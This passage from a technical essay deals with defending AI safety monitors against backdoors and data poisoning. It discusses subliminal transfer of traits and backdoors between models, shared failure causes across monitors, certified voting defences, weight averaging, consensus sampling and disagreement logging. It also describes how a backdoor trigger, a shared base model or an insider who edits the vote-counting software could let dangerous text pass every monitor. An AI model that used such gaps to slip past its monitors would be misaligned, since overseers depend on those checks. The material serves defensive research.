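They also found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked the answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. One large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, but the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). The judges still favoured similar models after the team controlled for accuracy. A monitor might likewise be lenient towards a model from its own family.

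Neither study measured verdicts on dangerous text, and both used models that are old by 2026 standards. A developer can get the missing data fairly easily by running two candidate monitors on the same labelled test set and calculating κ.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A shared base model may also let one model pass its traits to another through data that looks unrelated. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student then named the same animal as its favourite more often than before. They found that the effect largely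 required the teacher and student to share a base model.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that a harmless backdoor could partly pass from a teacher model to a student with the same base through training data that contained no visible sign of it. The student produced the planted behaviour on 23.5% of prompts with the trigger and on none without it. If something similar happened in a monitor's training data, a person reading the examples would not find the backdoor.

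Later experiments showed that a shared base model is not strictly necessary for transfer but makes it much stronger. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million number sequences, which a Qwen model instructed to love cats had written. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while the Llama student did so in a few percent.

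In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separately varied what teacher and student models had in common, using small models of about 160 million parameters. They counted how often a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every untreated control student. When teacher and student were the same model, this happened in 97% of runs, with a typical rise of 35 percentage points. When they differed in both their initial random weights and the order of their training data, it happened in 19% of runs, with a typical rise of 0.8 points. The largest rise in that group was still 61 points, so strong transfer between different base models is unlikely but possible.

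Two versions of one model do not count as different base models for this purpose. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compared an instruction-following and a reasoning version of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The internal direction associated with a trait in one version also helped predict the other version's output, but this did not happen across model families.

It is uncertain how often any of this would happen in a real training pipeline. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, but Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect usually faded when the instructions at the start of the prompt changed. Most of these experiments used numbers, while monitors learn from ordinary language. However, according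 to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, other researchers found in 2026 that natural-language data can carry traits across model families. A developer who changes the monitor's base model but keeps the same data generator may therefore remove only part of the risk.

### Shared mistakes are not shared backdoors

The evidence on correlated errors covers errors that nobody trained in deliberately. There is much less direct evidence on how often several monitors would share a backdoor, and most of the argument is based on how developers build monitors.

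Two monitors can share a backdoor even when their errors on ordinary test texts are barely correlated. If they were fine-tuned from one base model on different data, they might make quite different mistakes, with κ close to zero, yet both could have inherited the same backdoor. The test texts would not reveal it because they lack the trigger.

High correlation between monitors' errors can overstate the risk that they share a backdoor. Two strong models from rival companies may misjudge the same difficult texts, even though no insider or supplier had access to both. Ordinary attacks could exploit those shared mistakes, but a backdoor in one model would still be unlikely to appear in the other.

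So κ helps estimate how many ordinary dangerous texts two monitors will both miss. To estimate the risk of a shared backdoor, a developer has to examine where each monitor came from and who could have changed it. The 0.5% in the opening calculation is an assumption because nobody has measured how much of the risk real monitors share.

Natural Trojans fall between the two. If two monitors learned from the same public text, both might approve anything formatted like an exam question, and someone who discovered this could use the format much like a shared trigger. Testing both monitors on the same unusual formats might reveal this weakness.

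### What can differ between monitors

Hardware engineers make their designs diverse deliberately. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected every part of a triply redundant system. For critical hardware, engineers analyse what could make all the parts fail together and change the design to remove it. A monitor's developer could do the same for each stage of training.

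| What differs | Shared cause it removes | What could still affect both monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | a backdoor or weakness inherited from one model | web pages that both base models learned from |
| Data generator | a fault or hidden trait in the model that writes the examples | a gap in a shared written policy |
| Labels | one person or model marking certain dangerous texts harmless | dangerous texts missing from both datasets |
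| Staff | one insider with access to both | an accomplice, or a shared administrator |
| Supplier | one contractor or vendor who tampers with both | a source that both suppliers use |
| Method | a trigger that works on only one kind of monitor | poisoned examples used to train both kinds |

Some apparent differences between monitors are superficial. For example, two companies may fine-tune the same open model and sell the resulting monitors under different names. A developer can use the records of origin described earlier to trace such monitors back to their common source.

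Even unrelated base models are trained on much of the same public web text. Since roughly the same number of documents can be enough to poison a model of any tested size, the same poisoned pages could in principle backdoor several companies' base models. But the backdoor would have to survive each company's fine-tuning, so this seems a smaller risk than a shared dataset or a shared insider.

Keeping staff separate is probably the hardest part of making monitors independent. Two teams can train their monitors without access to each other's data, but someone has to deploy both and run the software that combines their outputs. A person who can change that software could bypass both monitors without a backdoor in either. Having two people review changes to the software would be more useful than adding a third monitor.

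A developer who can change only one or two things should start with whatever connects the monitors most closely. For a small company that fine-tunes two monitors from one downloaded model, that is probably the base model. For a large company that trains its own models and gives few people access to the weights, it is more likely the fine-tuning data and the people who can edit it.

### When the second monitor is weaker or costs more

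One objection to diversity is that the best available monitor is usually the one already in use. A second monitor with a different base model, data and staff will probably be less accurate and will take more work to maintain.

A less accurate second monitor can be the better choice, because it only has to catch what the first one misses. Suppose again that the first misses 50 of 1,000 dangerous texts. A second monitor that is just as accurate but makes similar mistakes might miss 30 of those 50. A weaker one might miss 200 of the 1,000 but only 20 of those 50, which would leave 20 dangerous texts undetected instead of 30.

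Goel and colleagues provide some evidence that weaker models can contribute something stronger models lack. They trained stronger models on weaker models' answers, across 12 model pairs and 15 tasks. The stronger model improved more when the two models' mistakes were less similar before training. The weaker models also correctly answered some questions that strong models trained on the true answers got wrong. Strong models trained on the weaker models' answers got 42% of those questions right. The tasks were general language problems, so the results are only suggestive for safety monitors.

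Adding a second, weaker monitor is most useful when the first has a backdoor. If the first monitor passes every message containing the trigger, and the second has no backdoor and catches 80% of dangerous messages, then about 20% of dangerous messages with the trigger get past both. An attacker could do better by learning which kinds of message the second monitor misses, but that requires extra attempts, each of which risks an alarm.

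False alarms are a more serious drawback. A second monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges would add 10,000 alerts per million. The developer could raise the second monitor's threshold, though it would then catch less, or run it on a random sample, as OpenAI does with traffic that its probes did not flag. Checking 5% of the traffic would produce about 500 false alerts per million exchanges. Sampling would not block most dangerous exchanges, but it could reveal that the first monitor was failing.

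A second probe would add very little computation. However, two probes on the same model depend on the same activations, so tampering that changes how the model represents dangerous material could affect both. A small separate classifier needs far more computation, but it can use a different base model.

Knight and Leveson complained that almost nobody had compared N-version programming with spending the same money on something else, such as better testing. Likewise, no published study compares the protection from a second monitor with that from a full review of the first monitor's training data. A review would help against poisoned examples but not against a backdoor in a downloaded base model, while a separately built monitor could help against either.

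## Combining monitors by voting, averaging and agreement

A developer who runs several monitors needs a rule for combining their verdicts into one decision. Suppose three monitors each have a 1% false positive rate and a 5% chance of containing a backdoor. Suppose also that false positives and backdoors both occur independently across monitors. The system could flag an exchange when any one monitor flags it, or only when at least two do. The last column of the table assumes that a monitor without a backdoor catches 95% of dangerous messages.

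| Rule | Harmless exchanges flagged | Chance that backdoors can silence the system | Triggered messages caught if one monitor has a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.0125% | 99.75% |
| At least two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% | 90% |

Out of a million harmless exchanges, the majority vote would wrongly flag about 300, while the any-one rule would wrongly flag about 29,700. However, backdoors are about 58 times more likely to be able to stop the majority vote from flagging an exchange. The any-one rule's false positive rate of about 3% is probably too high if a flag blocks the user, but it may be acceptable if a flag only sends the exchange to a larger model for a second look, since Anthropic's probe already escalates about 5.5% of traffic.

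A developer can also keep the rule that a text is flagged if any one of the three monitors flags it, and raise each monitor's threshold until it wrongly flags only a third of 1% of harmless texts. The three together then have a false positive rate of about 1%, the same as one monitor at the original threshold. Each monitor will miss more dangerous texts, although the other two will catch some of those.

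Real monitors tend to make mistakes on the same borderline texts, which narrows the gap between the rules. If all three wrongly flagged exactly the same 1% of harmless exchanges, both rules would have a false positive rate of 1%. The any-one rule's false positive rate is therefore usually lower than the one in the table, and the majority vote removes fewer false positives.

### Splitting the training data

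Voting can also protect against poisoned examples, with a mathematical guarantee. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, described a method with these steps:

1. Choose a number of parts, k, and a fixed rule that assigns each training example to one part. The rule may look only at the content of that example.
2. Train a separate model on each part, fixing the order of the examples and the random numbers in advance.
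3. Give each new input to all k models and return the label with the most votes.

Adding one example changes only one of the k parts. Because the training is repeatable, the models trained on the other k − 1 parts stay the same, so the example can change at most one vote.

This works only because the rule ignores an example's position in the file. If the first 600 examples went to one model and the next 600 to another, inserting one example at the top would move one example across each boundary, and every model could change.

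Suppose 50 models vote 40 to 10. Each changed vote takes one from the leading label and gives one to the other, so it reduces the lead of 30 by two. After 15 changes the vote is tied at 25 to 25. The verdict therefore tolerates 15 added examples if ties go to the leading label, and 14 if they go to the other. In general, the number of changes a verdict tolerates is

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋,

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, t is 0 if the winner would also win a tie and 1 if it would not, and the brackets mean rounding down. Levine and Feizi settle ties by a fixed order of labels, so a monitor's developer could put "harmful" first.

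Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes an example from one part and may add one to another. A 40 to 10 vote therefore tolerates only seven altered examples.

This number is called a certificate. It holds even if the attacker knows the whole dataset and the rule for splitting it, and the developer can calculate it without clean data. If an attacker added 14 examples or fewer, a 40 to 10 verdict would have been the same without them.

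*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) argues that this protection extends to backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. But in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) list triggered backdoors among the threats that remain unsolved.

### How many models a monitor would need

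In the earlier example, 50 of the 30,000 fine-tuning examples were poisoned. Fifty models could not guarantee a verdict against that many, since even a unanimous vote tolerates at most 25 changes. Guaranteeing a verdict against 50 added examples requires at least 100 models in complete agreement, each trained on about 300 examples.

A larger dataset makes it easier to defend by voting, since the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs barely grows with the dataset's size. A developer who doubles the data can train twice as many models on parts of the same size. If the models' votes split in the same proportions as before, the verdict can withstand twice as many poisoned examples.

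Anthropic's pipeline multiplied training examples by translating and paraphrasing them. If a developer splits the data after that step, copies of one poisoned example could end up in many parts and change many votes. The developer can avoid this by assigning each original example to one part and keeping all its copies there.

The certificate is also pessimistic, because it assumes that one poisoned example is enough to flip a model's vote. Ghitu and Wicker tried a published poisoning attack on three small language models, altering a tenth of the examples in a preference dataset (pairs of answers marked as better and worse). They compared one model trained on all the data with a vote among 20 models, each trained on a separate part. The attack succeeded less often against the vote in all 24 comparisons, and its success rate fell the most in one where it went from 47.0% to 1.9%.

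A certificate for 20 models covers at most ten changes, far fewer than the attack made. Each model was trained on only a twentieth of the poisoned examples, which may have been too few to plant a reliable backdoor.

### The cost in accuracy

Each model learns from only a fraction of the data, so it is less accurate. Levine and Feizi tested this on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs used to test spectral signatures. With the training data split into 50 parts, single models were right 56% of the time and the vote was right 70% of the time. An ordinary network trained on all the data gets above 90%. For half of the test images, the vote was correct and could tolerate at least nine changes to the training data. With 250 parts, the vote's accuracy fell to 56% and the number of tolerated changes fell to five, because the models were too inaccurate to agree.

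Voting reduced accuracy much less on handwritten digits, an easier task. A vote among 1,200 models was 96% accurate, and half of the verdicts were correct and would have stayed correct after up to 448 changes to the training data.

Levine and Feizi avoided most of the accuracy loss on photographs by letting the models share features learned from all the images without their labels. With 50 parts, accuracy rose to 91%. But this version guarantees a verdict only against changed labels, because it assumes the images themselves are trustworthy.

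Monitors fine-tuned from one base model gain accuracy in the same way, because they all start with what the base model knows. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of choosing the right software tool among 500 copies of a model with 1 billion parameters, so each copy trained on only 100 examples. The copies' vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the base model. The typical answer tolerated 249 changes, almost the maximum for 500 models.

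Running 500 models one after another took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3, although a developer with enough chips could run them all at once. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the system up to six times faster but lowered accuracy to 54%.

*Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) studied text classifiers, which more closely resemble monitors. It compared several defences and found that a variant of Deep Partition Aggregation worked best but required a lot of computation.

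Splitting the data would be much more practical for probes than for separate classifiers. By the earlier estimate, 50 probes would need about 0.25% of the computation of one small separate classifier.

### Later improvements

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models, chosen in a structured way that strengthens the guarantee. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a round of voting between the two leading labels, which helps when there are many labels. Ghitu and Wicker tested this on text generation, where each word a model might write counts as a label. For one model, the extra round raised the share of first words guaranteed to withstand nine changes to the training data from 10% to 42%. A monitor that only chooses between "harmful" and "harmless" would gain nothing, because the second round would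 repeat the first.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how easily each model would change its answer, instead of assuming that one poisoned example always flips a model's vote. This gives stronger guarantees with far fewer models. The calculation covers only changed labels and very wide networks, so it doesn't yet apply to a monitor built on a language model.

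There may be little room to improve on Deep Partition Aggregation. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) shows that the method is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the paper's unproved conjecture is true and the models being combined learn from as few examples as possible.

### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate covers only changes to the data that the developer split. If 50 monitors share a base model that already has a backdoor, splitting the fine-tuning data does not remove it. All 50 may pass a dangerous text that contains the trigger, and the unanimous vote then gets the highest possible certificate, 25 changes. The certificate is correct, since 25 poisoned fine-tuning examples could not have altered the verdict, but the verdict is wrong. This is a common-cause failure, and adding more models from the same base would raise the certified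 number without removing the backdoor.

The same problem arises when a helper model labels all the data. If it marks every text on some topic as harmless, it can affect thousands of examples across all the parts. The method is most useful against a contractor or an insider who can add only a few examples. It does not protect against someone who can change the base model or the software that counts the votes.

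### Averaging the weights

A vote among 50 monitors requires running all 50. Weight averaging, a form of model merging, produces a single model instead. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, used it to weaken backdoors. They took n models fine-tuned for the same task and averaged each weight:

W′ = (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_n) / n.

Fine-tuning models for the same task should change their weights in similar ways, so averaging the weights keeps most of what the models learned. If only one of n models has a backdoor, averaging shrinks the weight change that produces it to 1/n of its original size. Suppose a trigger lowers that model's harm score by 12 points, and a dangerous text normally scores 5 points above the threshold. In an average of six models, the trigger would lower the score by only about 2 points, and the monitor would still flag the text.

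This calculation treats the network as linear. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) reports that this is approximately true of models fine-tuned from the same starting point. Averaging two of them produces a model whose features in each layer are close to the average of the two models' features.

Arora and colleagues tested the method on text classifiers with five different backdoors. On film reviews, merging one backdoored model with one clean model left attack success rates between 35% and 66%. Merging all five backdoored models with a clean one cut the average attack success rate from 95% to 23%, and accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93%. Without the clean model, the average was about 26%, because each backdoor was present in only one of the five models.

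The remaining 23% overstates the backdoor's remaining effect, because the triggers alter the text enough that a clean model also got 18% of these inputs wrong. On offensive-language detection, the task in the study closest to a monitor's, merging lowered the average from 97% to 50.5%, only 8.1 points above the 42.4% that a clean model scored.

Averaging a backdoored model with a clean one works less well when the backdoored model has trained for longer. When the backdoored model had made nine passes through the data and the clean model three, 67% of attacks still worked after merging. The models must also have the same architecture and task. If every model has the same backdoor, averaging does not weaken it.

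In *BADJUDGE*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that model judges can be backdoored through their training data. For a judge that scored answers from 1 to 5, merging two backdoored models with equal weight, both fine-tuned from the same base, cut the attack success rate from 93.8% to 0%. The judge's agreement with a larger model rose from 45% to 54%. Further fine-tuning on clean data was less effective, leaving 6% of attacks working.

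The 0% comes from 80 test prompts with a rare word as the trigger. With so few prompts, the true rate could still be 3% or 4%. The main results on merging also leave out the team's toxicity classifier, which is more like a safety monitor than a judge of answer quality is.

*Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) combines compromised models in another way, by building a new model from parts of each. This method did better than the alternatives on several pairs of backdoors, but on one language task attacks still succeeded 24% to 44% of the time.

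Merging monitors conflicts with the advice to choose monitors that have little in common, because models can be averaged only if their weights correspond, which in practice means starting from the same base model. The developer also loses the separate verdicts, so they can no longer see when the monitors disagree. *From Parameters to Feature Space* warns that merging third-party models can spread compromised components, so a developer who downloads a model to dilute a suspected backdoor may bring in another one.

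Merging therefore makes most sense for monitors trained on separate parts of the data. A developer could build monitors on several base models, merge those that share a base model, and then let the merged monitors vote. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

### Consensus sampling

Counting votes works poorly for long answers, because two models almost never write exactly the same text. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, compare the probabilities that models assign to an answer instead. The user has k models and assumes that s of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random, takes an answer y from it, and accepts y with probability

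(average of the s lowest probabilities for y) / (average of all k probabilities for y).

If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains.

Suppose two of three models are safe, and the third has a backdoor that makes it give a certain dangerous answer with probability 0.9. The safe models each give that answer with probability 0.001. When the algorithm draws the dangerous answer, it accepts it with probability 0.001/0.301, or about one in 300. It always accepts an answer that all three models are equally likely to give.

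Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the safest s of k models. To get past this bound, an attacker would have to plant a backdoor with the same trigger in more than k − s of the k models.

An algorithm that always abstains is safe, so safety alone does not require a majority of safe models. A guarantee that the algorithm usually answers requires more than half of the models to be safe, and the safe ones must often give similar probabilities to the same answers. If two of three models are safe and their probability distributions overlap by 20%, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. Getting this below 1% takes 44 rounds, and the risk is then at most 44 times the safe models' average risk.

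In a small test with image generators, one of three sources hid a secret number in its pictures. The algorithm returned none of those pictures for any of 30 prompts, and by four rounds it had stopped abstaining. Long text is harder, because even harmless language models may overlap very little, and the algorithm would then abstain almost every time.

Monitors avoid this difficulty because they choose between two verdicts. Kalai and colleagues point out that agreement and overlap are the same thing for such decisions. If k monitors each answer "harmful" or "harmless", and s of them are assumed safe, the algorithm can return a verdict only if more than k − s monitors support it. For three monitors with two assumed safe, this is a majority vote that sometimes abstains. With only one assumed safe, all three must agree. A developer could apply either rule without sampling and send the remaining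 cases to a person.

The guarantee itself is much less useful for monitors. It was designed for outputs that a safe model would almost never produce, such as a particular secret number. A good monitor might still pass 5% of dangerous texts, and after 20 rounds the limit on risk would be 20 times 5%, or 100%. The principle of acting only on verdicts that enough monitors support is still useful.

The same principle could help when several helper models label training data for a new monitor. The developer could keep only the examples on which enough labellers agree and have a person check the rest. A backdoor in one labeller would then be less likely to reach the new monitor.

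### Disagreement as a signal

A developer can use the monitors' verdicts to record disagreements as well as to block exchanges. With three monitors, the system could block whatever at least two flag and log whatever only one flags. At the rates in the opening example, it would wrongly block about 300 exchanges in a million and log about 29,400 harmless ones. Users wouldn't notice the logging, but nobody could read that many exchanges closely.

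The total number of disagreements is little help in detecting a backdoor. Suppose monitors A, B and C read a million harmless exchanges and 500 ordinary dangerous ones. They will disagree on about 29,800 of them. If an attacker then sends 100 dangerous messages with a trigger that stops A from flagging them, the total rises by about 100, which is less than the variation of about 170 expected by chance.

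A more revealing measure is how often each monitor passes an exchange that both of the others flag. Without a backdoor, each does this about 122 times, on 99 harmless exchanges and 23 dangerous ones. The attack adds about 90 to A's count and nothing to B's or C's. Chance typically moves the count by about 11, so a rise from 122 to 212 would be hard to put down to chance, but five triggered messages would still go unnoticed.

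These figures assume that the monitors make mistakes independently. When their mistakes overlap, the normal counts are higher and small attacks are harder to detect. A monitor can also differ from the others for reasons other than a backdoor, such as a higher threshold or training data based on an older policy. The developer would have to measure each monitor's normal count and expect it to change after an update or when users ask about new topics.

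An unusual count is therefore a reason to read the exchanges it includes. If many of them share a phrase, a style or a topic, the developer can add that feature to other dangerous texts and see whether A passes those too. This test would find a natural Trojan as readily as a planted backdoor, and the developer would want to fix either.

Models trained on separate parts of the data disagree constantly because each is weak. The size of the majority is therefore more informative than whether the models disagree. One or two poisoned examples could change the outcome of a 26 to 24 vote for "harmless". Ghitu and Wicker suggest a warning that prompts users to check any detail with a weak certificate. A monitoring system could likewise send close votes to a reviewer, though most would probably be ordinary borderline cases.

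All of this requires the monitors to read the same exchanges. In a sequence like Anthropic's, only the probe reads the exchanges it clears as harmless, so they produce no disagreement to record. Running both monitors on a random 5% of traffic would fill that gap, but collecting the same evidence would take 20 times as long as running both on all traffic. A backdoor that all the monitors share would not show up in the log, because they would all classify the message as harmless.
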